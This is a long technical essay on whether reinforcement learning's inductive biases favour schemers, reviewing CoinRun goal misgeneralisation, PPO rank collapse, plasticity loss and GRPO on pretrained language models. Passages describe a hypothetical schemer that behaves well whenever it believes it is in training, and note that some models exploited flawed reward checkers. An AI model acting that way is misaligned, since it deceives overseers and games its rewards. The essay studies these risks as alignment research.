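Byrnes is right that the example is limited. Randomly placed coins correct a CoinRun agent because an agent with the wrong goal loses reward in those levels, but a schemer would collect the coin anyway. Replaying high-regret levels would not expose it either, since it would have no regret in any level it believed was part of training. The first commenter's evidence still counts against the cruder view that policy gradient picks arbitrarily among the rules that fit, at least for small networks that learn one game from scratch. But these agents often learned rules other than the intended ones, and in the corner maze thousands of counterexamples did not change that.

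## Networks trained on changing data

The CoinRun agents may have kept running right because that was the first rule that earned them a reward. If early learning can persist like this, the function prior, which describes networks before training, may poorly predict the policies that training produces. These policies learn from continually changing (non-stationary) data, and the effects of such data can persist after the changes stop.

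### A simplicity score for untrained networks

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *SimBa*, designed a network architecture for reinforcement learning that was meant to have a strong simplicity bias. Their complexity measure is close to the notion of simplicity that Belrose and Pope use. A Fourier transform writes a function f as a sum of waves, and f̃(k) is the size of the wave with frequency k. The complexity of f is the average frequency, weighted by size:

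c(f) = Σ_k k·f̃(k) / Σ_k f̃(k).

The complexity c(f) is 5.5 for a function f made of two equally large waves with frequencies 1 and 10, and 1.9 if the slow wave is nine times as large as the fast one. The simplicity score of an architecture is the average of 1/c(f) over random starting parameters.

To estimate the score, Lee and colleagues gave each architecture two inputs between −100 and 100 and a single output. They drew 100 sets of random parameters and computed each network's output on a 300 by 300 grid of points. Each network's outputs form a greyscale image, whose frequencies give c(f). The method and the code come from *Neural Redshift*.

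SimBa has three components. Observation normalisation rescales each observation by its running mean and variance. Residual blocks add their output to their input, which leaves a direct linear path through the network. Layer normalisation keeps the activations on a consistent scale.

Most of the experiments used soft actor-critic (SAC) on simulated humanoids and dogs. SAC is off-policy, meaning that it learns from stored data that older policies collected. Unlike REINFORCE, it updates its actor to choose actions that the critic rates highly, with an entropy bonus. Compared with a plain network, residual connections raised the average return by 50 points, layer normalisation by 150, and all the components together by 550. Across 12 architectures of about 4.5 million parameters each, the correlation between simplicity score and return was 0.54, and it was 0.79 among those that rescale observations.

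The rescaling fits the hypothesis badly, because removing it from SimBa increased the simplicity score but lowered the return. Lee and colleagues suspect that the score doesn't capture the effect of rescaling because the test inputs, unlike real observations, cover the grid uniformly. If so, the score can be wrong for the inputs an agent actually meets.

The scaling test widened the actor and the critic on three humanoid tasks, from 0.1 million to 17 million parameters. The plain network got worse as it grew, while SimBa kept improving. When scaled separately, larger critics generally helped, while larger actors tended to reduce the return. The SimBa paper suggests that the actor may have a less complex function to learn. The benefit of size therefore came mainly from the critic, which estimates returns, whereas the dispute over scheming is about the actor, which chooses actions.

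There is much less evidence on policy gradient. Lee and colleagues tested SimBa with PPO in only one environment, the open-ended game Craftax, training for a billion steps. The agent learned to make iron tools sooner than an agent with plain networks, and it beat difficult enemies in far fewer steps. So the architecture helps a policy-gradient method too, but the scaling test and the comparison of scores with returns used only SAC.

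### Complexity after training

Lee and colleagues did not measure the complexity of any trained policy. They formally define the simplicity score as an average over the functions that training produces, but they measured it at initialisation instead because, they say, optimisation on changing data is so random that comparing architectures after convergence is difficult. They justify the substitution with earlier studies, including that of Valle Pérez and colleagues, in which a network's initial complexity correlated with the complexity of the function it learned. Those studies are about random networks and supervised learning, so the substitution assumes that the initial bias survives training on changing data, which is what we want to find out.

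Two agents end up visiting different situations, so the complexity of their behaviour depends on which situations researchers include. Fixing a set of observations in advance and computing the actor's complexity on it before and after training would partly solve this problem. Randomness between runs is easier to handle because researchers can average over many runs.

The return can't replace that measurement, because SimBa's components may help for a different reason. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists layer normalisation and residual connections among the successful remedies for loss of plasticity, the gradual decline in a network's ability to learn anything new. Both components also raise the simplicity score. Removing either one changes both the initial bias and the stability of training, so we can't tell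 from the ablation which change mattered.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that large networks struggle with non-stationary data because they overfit to early data and then adapt poorly. They found that the sizes of SimBa's weights, features and gradients fluctuated widely during training. To make training more stable, their successor, SimbaV2, rescales weights and features to a fixed length and keeps rewards on a steady scale. Over 57 control tasks with SAC, it reached a normalised score of 0.848, against 0.818 for the most heavily trained version of SimBa.

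Ma and colleagues enlarged SimBa further and found that its performance fell once it was more than twice as wide as the standard version or any deeper. Deleting a random share of the weights once, before training, raised returns by up to 40% in the largest networks and strengthened the simplicity bias by the SimBa measure. These experiments again used SAC and a related off-policy method, so they do not extend the PPO result. They do show that a high simplicity score at the start, which SimBa has, is not enough for a network to keep training well as it grows.

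### The same final data, reached by different routes

Supervised learning gives the cleanest evidence that changing data have a lasting effect on a network, because an experimenter can change the data in a controlled way and then stop. In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, altering the training set in one of three ways for the first 1,000 passes through the data and then using the full, correct set for another 1,500.

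| Training data in the first 1,000 passes | Final training error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| Full, correct set throughout | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Random labels, redrawn at every pass and gradually corrected | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Fixed wrong labels, gradually corrected | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| Small part of the set, gradually enlarged | 0.18% | 23.4% |

All four networks fit the final training set almost perfectly, but the last network's test error is 58% higher than the first's. The extra 1,500 passes did not eliminate this difference.

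This conflicts with the picture of training as a draw from a fixed posterior. The posterior P_B(f | S) depends on the function prior and the final training set S, which are the same in all four rows. The last row is the strongest evidence, because its labels were never wrong. A Bayesian learner that sees a tenth of the data first and the rest later ends with the same posterior as one that sees everything at once, but training the network in these two ways gave different results. In linear control, training history mattered because it determined which states the controller visited, whereas here it mattered even though every network finished training on the same data.

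We could restore a Bayesian description by treating the partly trained network as a new prior at each stage. But the odds between two functions would then depend on the order of the training data, not on the architecture alone.

With ten classes, a random function that fits the training set would have a test error of about 90%. Even the worst network generalises far better than that, so most of the bias towards sensible functions survived. The error rose by a factor of 1.6, less than the factor of 2.6 between the best and worst optimisers in Mingard and colleagues' digit experiments. On their scale, training history looks like another second-order effect, and like the others it could still decide between two solutions that are about equally probable.

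Igl and colleagues explain the damage with the legacy feature hypothesis, which holds that a network tends to reuse features it has already learned when the data change, even if better ones exist. The hypothesis predicts that old features do the most harm when they are useful but not very good, because a network would discard useless ones. To test this, they trained networks for 700 passes on data with a fixed share of errors or omissions, then for 800 passes on the full set. They measured how useful the early features were by fitting only a new last layer to them. Features that gave about 30% accuracy hardly affected the final result, while features that gave about 60% caused a marked drop. A simple loss of flexibility is also an unlikely cause, since the networks with the least useful features recovered well.

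They then trained a fresh network to copy the damaged network's answers on the training images, without using the true labels. The copy gave nearly the same answers as the damaged network on those images, but on new images it was as accurate as a network trained in the ordinary way. Starting from random parameters restored the bias that the damaged network had partly lost.

The evidence about agents is less direct. In a method called ITER, Igl and colleagues periodically trained a fresh network to imitate a PPO agent, then continued training with the copy. This improved results in a maze of connected rooms and, on average, in six video games that tested agents on unseen levels. In one of the games, Climber, the test score improved but the training score did not, as we would expect if the original agent's features had suffered in the way the classifier's had. But copying a network into an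 identical one can improve test accuracy in supervised learning even when the data never change, which could also explain the result. Igl and colleagues mention this earlier finding, but their agent experiments do not fully separate the two effects. They claim only that non-stationarity might contribute to agents' poor generalisation.

### Learning from its own predictions

A reinforcement learner's training data can also change because the learner makes its own targets. This happens in value-based methods, which train a network to predict the return of each action and choose the action with the highest prediction. In Q-learning, the target is the reward just received plus the discounted best prediction that an older copy of the network makes for the next situation. Fitting a network to such targets is called bootstrapping.

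Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that bootstrapping makes a network's features, the outputs of its last hidden layer, collapse into fewer independent directions. The singular values of a matrix listing the features for many situations measure how much they vary in each direction. The effective rank is the smallest number of directions that account for 99% of the sum of the singular values. On Atari games, networks with 512 features ended with an effective rank of only 20 to 100. Performance generally fell as the rank did, and taking more gradient steps on the same data lowered both further.

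The researchers narrowed down the cause with several controls in small gridworlds and on Atari. The rank still collapsed when they trained on a fixed dataset, when they held the policy constant, and when they reinitialised the network before each round of fitting. It did not collapse when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with the total rewards observed or with the correct values. So the collapse requires neither new situations nor old features left in the weights. A fresh network repaired the damage in the classifiers that Igl and colleagues trained, but it does not help here because the targets carry over the effects of earlier training.

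One of Kumar and colleagues' two theoretical models shows how the damage accumulates. In this model, gradient descent with early stopping learns each component of the target only in part, and learns strong components more completely than weak ones. If each round of fitting recovers 91% of a strong component and 50% of a weak one, the discount factor is 0.99, and every situation leads back to itself, then a reward of 1 in each component gives each a true value of 100. Fitting the true values once gives estimates of 91 and 50. With bootstrapping, each round's shortfall enters the next round's target, and the estimates settle at about 9.2 and 1.0. The weak estimate falls from a little over half the strong one after a single fit to about a ninth.

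Supervised training also has an implicit bias toward strong components, which often improves generalisation there. Bootstrapping applies this bias repeatedly to the network's own output. Kumar and colleagues tried a penalty that keeps the singular values more equal. On small fixed Atari datasets, it improved a standard Q-learning method on all 16 games, with a median gain of 74.5%. When agents collected their own data, one algorithm had a median gain of 20.6% and another a loss of 11.5%. They say the penalty treats a symptom, not the cause.

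REINFORCE uses observed returns, as did the control in which the collapse disappeared, so we should not expect this mechanism in its policy. In PPO, the critic's targets usually mix observed rewards with the critic's own estimates, so the critic does some bootstrapping. The actor never fits its own predictions, so if its features also collapse, something else must be the cause.

### Collapse in PPO

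*No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) found that the actor's features can collapse to a low rank during PPO training. The experiments covered six Atari games and four simulated robots, with five runs for each setting and, in most cases, separate networks for actor and critic. The paper measured rank as the number of directions that hold 99% of the features' variance. To vary the effect of changing data, it changed the number of passes that PPO makes over each batch before collecting a new one. More passes fit the network more closely to data from a policy that PPO is about to replace.

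The inputs to the last hidden layer grew steadily in every task. The actor's rank eventually declined in five of the six games and in seven of eight robot set-ups (four robots, each with two activation functions). The return collapsed in three of the games and on three of the robots. Extra passes made the collapse happen earlier, but it happened with every setting when training lasted long enough. In the game Phoenix, the critic's rank was still high when the actor failed, so the critic's collapse cannot have caused the actor's.

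The collapsed policies gave many actions a substantial probability, but the probabilities were the same in every situation. Nearly all the neurons in the last hidden layer had stopped responding, so the output came from the final layer's constant terms. Unlike in the actor-critic theorem of Hu and colleagues, the high entropy did not come from spreading probability over several optimal actions.

PPO has a safeguard that should have prevented this. It stops rewarding a change in an action's probability once the probability has moved by more than a set fraction from the old policy's. The safeguard applies to each situation separately, so it depends on an update for one situation hardly affecting the others. Moalla and colleagues show that this condition fails when only one feature still varies. The features of all situations are then multiples of one another, and an update for one situation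 changes the policy in the rest. An action's probability that has already reached its limit in one situation keeps moving because of updates made for another. Poor features therefore weaken the safeguard, and the larger policy changes that follow damage the features further.

The network also doesn't recover. Moalla and colleagues took copies of the actor from different stages of training and trained each for a fixed number of steps to match the outputs of a random network. The remaining error rose sharply around the collapse, so the actor had lost the ability to learn even an unrelated function.

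Their remedy penalises changes from one policy to the next in the inputs to the hidden layers. It raised the rank and prevented the collapse in the two games where they examined it most closely. Their networks were fairly small and had no layer normalisation or weight decay, so PPO agents built like SimBa may be less prone to collapse.

### Why low rank is not the useful kind of simplicity

A policy that takes the same action in every state is as simple as possible, by both program length and frequency. Training on changing data therefore sometimes makes a policy simpler, but not in the sense relevant to the counting argument, because the simplicity bias of supervised learning chooses among functions that all fit the data. The collapsed actors instead moved from a good policy to a simpler and much worse one.

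Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that a network trained by supervised learning behaves like a compressor. It minimizes the combined length of two descriptions, one of its hypothesis and one of whatever the hypothesis fails to predict. A simpler hypothesis is therefore better only if it shortens the first description by more than it lengthens the second. In a partly synthetic benchmark, they found that the features networks rely on change as the training data grow, much as an ideal compressor's would. A collapsed policy also has a short description, but it loses most of its return, so its simplicity isn't the kind this trade-off favors.

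The posterior over policies also rules out such a change. In the free energy formula that Elliott and colleagues derived, more episodes shift probability towards policies with less regret, even complex ones. Moalla and colleagues' actors instead moved towards policies with more regret the longer they trained.

Feature rank is also a poor measure of how simple a function is. A single feature can encode whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, so the rank is 1 even though the function has the highest possible frequency. A network that copies 100 independent inputs to its output computes a very simple function but needs a rank of 100. Rank depends on how the last layer represents the states in a batch, so two networks that compute the same function can have different ranks.

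The experiments show the same loose connection. When Igl and colleagues' classifiers generalised badly, they were using more features. In Ma and colleagues' large networks, deleting weights raised both the rank of the critic's features and the simplicity score. Moalla and colleagues found that sharing layers between actor and critic lowered the rank and reduced the number of failed runs in two games with frequent rewards, but destroyed the policy in a game with rare rewards. They cannot say exactly how low the rank can go before it becomes harmful, though in Atari the problems seemed to start below ten.

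### Loss of plasticity today

Collapse is the extreme case of a loss of plasticity. Researchers agree that this loss happens in deep reinforcement learning but disagree about its cause. *AltNet* (2025) calls the precise cause unknown and uses performance as a stand-in for plasticity, which makes it hard to tell apart a network that can't learn and one that has nothing left to learn. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) derives two causal mechanisms from theory. It focuses on the one that weakens the gradients and proposes reweighting the training samples to counter it.

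Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, say that many measurements correlate with plasticity loss but that nobody has clearly identified its causes. They studied PPO with policies that add Gaussian noise to their actions and found that the amount of noise significantly affects how much plasticity the network loses. This matters for the comparison with supervised learning because the noise is a setting of the policy and has no counterpart in a fixed dataset. Changing exploration could alter which policy a run reaches both by changing the states it visits, as in linear control, and by changing how well the network can still learn from them.

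In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added noise to the observations and actions of SAC agents on three control tasks. The noise could speed up plasticity loss in harder tasks, but in easier ones it could act as a regulariser and preserve plasticity. The loss was greatest early in training. In the hardest noisy settings, the main failure was instability in the critic's bootstrapped learning, so a problem specific to value-based learning can easily be mistaken for a general effect of changing data.

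An early loss of plasticity would favour whatever policy the agent learned first, whether or not it was simple. This explanation of the CoinRun failure is hard to distinguish from simplicity bias, because the first rule an agent finds is often simple. The copying experiment of Igl and colleagues suggests a way to tell them apart. Researchers could take an agent that runs past the coin and train a fresh network to imitate its actions, using only levels with the coin at the far right, where those actions fit both "go right" and "go to the coin". If the copy also ran past coins in new places, that would suggest networks favour "go right" even without the agent's training history. If the copy went for the coin more often than the original did, the history of policy-gradient training would account for part of the failure.

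## Reinforcement learning on pretrained language models

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers. Its reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model, whereas the CoinRun agents started from scratch, so the relevant prior is centred on that model. The prior on a single answer is how often the pretrained model already writes it, and the prior on a whole policy is how much of the parameter space near the pretrained parameters produces it.

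If reinforcement learning changes the model little, the trained model keeps its biases from pretraining, and the evidence from supervised learning applies to it indirectly. But a long enough run might lead to behaviour that the pretrained model almost never showed, and then the biases of policy gradient itself would matter much more.

### One step of training

Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer against a known solution or runs the model's code on tests. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, write out the step for GRPO. The model samples a group of answers to one prompt, and the checker gives each answer a reward r_i of 1 or 0. GRPO converts the rewards into advantages,

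A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation,

and changes the parameters to make every token (a word or part of a word) in answer i more or less probable in proportion to A_i. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. All the tokens in an answer share one weight, so a right answer that takes a pointless detour reinforces the detour as well.

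GRPO also keeps PPO's clipping, which limits large changes in each token's probability. When the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, the advantages are zero and the prompt has no effect. With eight answers per group, a model that solves a problem 10% of the time gets at least one right in 57% of groups, while a model that solves it 0.1% of the time does so in only 0.8%. At first, the model therefore learns mostly from problems that it could already solve occasionally after pretraining.

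Use of the KL penalty varies. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) lists ten publicly released models trained with reinforcement learning or related methods, seven of which used a KL penalty. One of the seven is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained directly from a pretrained base model. Several academic experiments omit the penalty so that it does not constrain the model.

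### Sharper answers or new ones

One way to see whether reinforcement learning adds anything new to a pretrained model is to give the pretrained model many tries at each problem. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the models trained with reinforcement learning did better at k = 1, but the pretrained models overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a pretrained 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems at k = 128 than its reinforcement-learned version.

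In their most controlled experiment, they trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems using GRPO with no KL penalty. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| GRPO steps | Training problems, 1 try | Training problems, 256 tries | Held-out problems, 1 try | Held-out problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
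| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

In the first 150 steps, first-try accuracy rose almost equally on training and held-out problems. In the next 300, it rose by 16 points on the training problems and by only 3 on the held-out ones. The model seems to have learned something general first and then mostly specifics of the training problems. This order resembles the one seen in the cheese grid and the recurrent networks, though here the later gains are closer to memorisation than to a better policy.

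We can also roughly compare these figures with the posterior over answers. For any β, that posterior raises the odds of a right answer on every training problem that the pretrained model ever solves. As β shrinks, first-try accuracy on the training problems would rise to at least 67.2%. GRPO reached 42.5%, and the share of problems that it could solve in 256 tries fell. Stopping early could explain the lower accuracy, but not why some training problems became harder.

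Adding a KL term didn't help. With a coefficient of 0.001, first-try accuracy was about the same and pass@128 was much lower. A penalty that weak has almost no effect on the optimal policy, which is practically the pretrained model conditioned on being right. That policy could still solve every problem the pretrained model could, so the formula for the optimum describes these runs badly. Less varied sampling explains at most part of the loss, because when Yue and colleagues made the trained model's sampling random enough that its answers were as varied as the pretrained model's, the pretrained model still solved more problems at large k.

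For behaviour that the pretrained model almost never shows, the best evidence is the list of problems each model can solve. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the pretrained model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a range of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the pretrained model also solved 19 of them. But pass@k cannot reliably detect very rare behaviour. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, the probability that at least one of 256 tries succeeds is 92%, but if it solves the problem 0.1% of the time, the probability is only 23%.

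Yue and colleagues also measured the probability that the pretrained model assigned to the trained model's answers, which was about as high as for the likelier of its own answers. This test used only two problems, with 16 answers from each model, so it's suggestive at best. A comparison with distillation, in which a model learns by supervised training from a stronger model's worked answers, is more informative. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model beat its pretrained version at every k, so the limit on the models trained by reinforcement learning did not come from the size of the network.

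Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training is "bounded" by the base model. That fairly describes runs of a few hundred steps, but the policy gradient has no such bound built in, because each step samples from the current model, not the original one. Suppose a hard problem needs three unusual moves, each of which the pretrained model makes 1% of the time. If the moves are independent, it makes all three once in a million tries. But easier problems may need only one of them, and training on those could make each move common within a few thousand samples. The trained model could then solve the hard problem, which the pretrained model would not have solved in any realistic number of tries.

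A curriculum, which orders problems from easy to hard, exploits this. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts Yue and colleagues in its title. However, they leave open whether much more training could take a model past its starting point, and they suggest that repeated interaction with an environment might.

### Random rewards

If a reward carries no information, every policy has the same expected return, so any consistent change in the model's behaviour is implicit bias. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with such a reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba had pretrained on a great deal of mathematics. The model solved 49.4% of the problems in the MATH-500 benchmark before this training. The table shows the gain after 300 steps with each kind of reward.

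| An answer earns a reward of 1 if | Gain on MATH-500, percentage points |
|---|---|
| it is correct | 29.1 |
| it matches the model's own most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| it matches a wrong answer that the model often gives | 24.1 |
| a coin comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it puts something in the required answer box | 13.8 |

Before training, 65% of the model's answers contained Python code, although it had no means of running any. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, and the rest 28.0%. Under random rewards, the share with code rose to as much as 95.6%. If the accuracy of each style had stayed the same, that shift alone would have raised overall accuracy to about 59%, which would account for nearly half of the gain. This calculation is crude because the problems that the model first answered in code may have been easier. But a direct test supports it. When Shao and colleagues made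 the model begin each answer with a statement that it would use Python, its accuracy rose by 15 points without any training.

So when the reward didn't favor any policy over the others, GRPO amplified the model's most common habit, which happened to be a good one for this model. In the three-action example, too, policy gradient amplified the tied action that started out more probable. This amplification doesn't depend on whether the habit is simple. Writing a program and making up its output is hardly a simpler way to solve a problem than working it out in words.

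Other models gained much less from random or otherwise uninformative rewards. The Llama models from Meta and the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI performed about the same after this training or got worse. Qwen2.5-7B and a version of OLMo2-7B used code in 92% and 98% of their answers, respectively, and were right less often when they did. About 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's gain from the rewards that changed its habits came from problems where it switched from code to words. An informative reward can therefore override a strong habit when the model already sometimes uses a better alternative.

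Researchers disagree about why random rewards have any effect. The expected advantage is zero, so an exact, unclipped policy gradient would leave the model unchanged. Shao and colleagues point to GRPO's clip, which limits increases in a token's probability to a fixed proportion. With a limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.6 in one round, but only from 0.01 to 0.012. When they removed the clip in three ways, none of the runs reproduced the gain over 650 steps, and runs with different random seeds improved or got worse by chance. We would expect this drift from REINFORCE with tied options, where sampling noise eventually makes the policy settle on one of them.

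Chen and colleagues dispute the explanation. They derive an upper bound on the clip's effect that shrinks with the step size, and argue that the effect is too weak to work as a learning signal. In their account, the clip makes the model more confident, but that alone does not make it more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and in QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, so such gains may not be limited to the Qwen-Math models.

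Contamination is the third candidate explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Many of the problems were evidently in Qwen's training data. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The review leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect real improvements in ability.

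*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) supports the view that the starting model matters most. It reports that when two versions of a model trained on identical answers with identical random rewards, one changed more than the other. Training on strings of random tokens also had very different results depending on whether a mathematics instruction accompanied the strings. The instruction apparently brings out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

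In all three explanations for the gains, the outcome depends on what the pretrained model tends to do. The same is true when a reward is informative but flawed. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a model can't exploit a flaw in the checker if it never produces the behaviour that triggers the flaw. It also notes that Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after priming, while Qwen models of similar size did not.

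### How many parameters change

Mukherjee and colleagues compared the released models with their versions before reinforcement learning and found that between 68.5% and 96.0% of the parameters had not changed. Changing so few parameters would seem to be strong evidence that a model stays close to where it started. In the closest these studies come to a long run, 86.0% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's parameters stayed the same through more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning, which continues training on example answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

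The unchanged parameters were spread over nearly all the layers. Mukherjee and colleagues retrained a model while freezing every parameter that had not changed the first time, and got almost the same model. Runs with different random seeds had about 60% of their changed parameters in common, compared with 37% expected by chance.

A rounding effect probably explains much of this. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their training with 32-bit numbers instead of bfloat16, a 16-bit format with few significant digits. The model performed identically, but the sparsity disappeared. In bfloat16, a weight near 0.01 can change only in steps of about 0.00006, so an update of 0.00001 is rounded away. Weights closer to zero have smaller steps, so the same update can change them. This might also be why different seeds change many of the same parameters, since the same weights are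 small in every run.

The sparsity is thus mainly evidence that the updates were small. It isn't specific to policy gradient. The two models with the most unchanged parameters, 96.0% and 95.2%, learned from fixed sets of rated or ranked answers, not from their own samples. Small updates can also change behaviour a great deal, because thousands of tiny changes in the same direction add up. When Shenfeld and colleagues tested predictors of the loss of old skills, three measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58% of the variation, while a measure of change in the outputs explained 96%.

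### Closeness to the pretrained model

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that, among all the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find those whose outputs on that task have a small KL divergence from the pretrained model's, even without a penalty on that divergence. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with GRPO and with supervised fine-tuning, and tried dozens of settings for each method. On unrelated benchmarks, the models trained with GRPO kept nearly all their earlier performance as they improved at the new task, while the fine-tuned models lost a good deal of it, most sharply when trained on mathematics. A robot-control model showed the same contrast.

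They ran two further tests to find out why. A version of REINFORCE that rewards right answers and ignores wrong ones behaved like GRPO. A method that learns from right and wrong answers written by other models behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The benefit therefore comes from sampling the model's own answers, not from punishing mistakes. Supervised training on answers sampled from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning did as well as reinforcement learning. So the training data determines how far the model moves, and the gap between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning depends partly on which labels the fine-tuned model gets. In the mathematics and science experiments, the labels came from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, whose styles differ from Qwen's.

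The theoretical argument is weaker than the experiments. Shenfeld and colleagues state a theorem that, with rewards of 0 and 1, policy gradient converges to the optimal policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. In the three-action example, however, plain policy gradient ends at (1, 0, 0), while the nearest optimal policy is (0.625, 0.375, 0).

The proof treats each update as conditioning the current policy on being right, then fitting the network to the result as closely as possible. A real gradient step moves the network only a little of the way toward that fit. The proof does allow imperfect fits if the errors over the whole run have a finite sum. In the example, the error at each step is about equal to the probability of the wrong action, which eventually falls like 1/(2t), so the errors have an infinite sum. Natural policy gradient meets the finite-sum condition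 because the probability of the wrong action falls exponentially, and it does reach the nearest optimal policy. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge a different gap, that networks need not have the mathematical structure the theorem assumes.

Their smallest experiment also suggests that policy-gradient training doesn't reach the correct policy closest to the pretrained one. They first trained a small network on pictures of clothing and of digits, giving each digit a randomly chosen label of the same parity (odd or even). They then trained it further on the digits alone, counting any of the five labels with the right parity as correct. For each image, they calculated the distribution over correct labels that was closest to the pretrained network's. Supervised training on labels from that distribution preserved more of the network's skill with clothing than reinforcement learning did. Policy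 gradient still stayed closer to the pretrained network than supervised training on arbitrary labels did.

Closeness to the original model on the training prompts also predicted behaviour elsewhere, which the formula for the posterior over answers could not do. The KL divergence on the new task explained 71% of the variation in forgetting on unrelated benchmarks. Internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs also stayed much closer to the original after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning, with similarities of 0.94 and 0.56, where 1 means no change. However, these measurements are averages over ordinary text and skills, so a policy that changed its behaviour only on a rare cue would barely affect them.

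### Telling the two readings apart

The 2025 experiments mostly support the view that training stays near the pretrained model, at least for models of up to 32 billion parameters and fairly short runs. Under those conditions, training favours a solution that is common in the pretrained model over an equally rewarded one that is rare. The supervised evidence on simplicity then carries over only through pretraining, because policy gradient keeps whatever pretraining made common, whether that is a simple policy or an odd habit. If this view is right, the odds of a schemer depend heavily on how readily a pretrained model produces scheming.

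One measurement would show when a run leaves this regime. Take a prompt that the pretrained model answers correctly with probability p and the trained model with probability a. The smallest possible KL divergence of the trained model from the pretrained one is

a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − p)).

A model achieves this minimum only if it sharpens, meaning that it moves probability from wrong answers to right ones without changing the relative odds within each group. Any divergence above the minimum measures how much the model has also changed those relative odds. Researchers can estimate the divergence by sampling answers from the trained model and averaging the log ratio of their probabilities under the two models.

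In Yue and colleagues' run, average first-try accuracy on the training problems rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, which requires a divergence from the starting model of at least about 0.36. That is small for an answer hundreds of words long, so a model can improve a lot while changing little. With random rewards, the minimum divergence is zero because the model can earn the same reward without changing. Yet under random rewards the use of code rose from 65% to 95.6%, which implies a divergence of at least 0.28.

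If the excess levels off as training continues, the model is staying near its starting point. If it keeps growing over thousands of steps, reward is moving the model further away. The excess also rises when only the wording changes, so researchers would have to sort answers by strategy, much as Shao and colleagues did when they searched for Python. Researchers could then measure how often the pretrained model uses each strategy, including on prompts unlike those in training.

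That would show how far the model moves, but not whether policy gradient picks policies in proportion to their share of nearby parameter space. To test that, researchers would have to sample many networks from a posterior centred on the pretrained parameters and weighted by reward, then compare their behaviour on new prompts with that of many policy-gradient runs. Yue and colleagues compared answers, and Shenfeld and colleagues compared training methods against one ideal distribution of labels, but neither group sampled networks this way.

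The three-layer parity network would be a good place to start. Shenfeld and colleagues already collected about 500 trained versions of it for each method, including checkpoints from partway through training. Each image has five equally correct labels, so researchers could test whether the policy-gradient runs choose among those labels, and label unseen images, with the same frequencies as the sampled networks.
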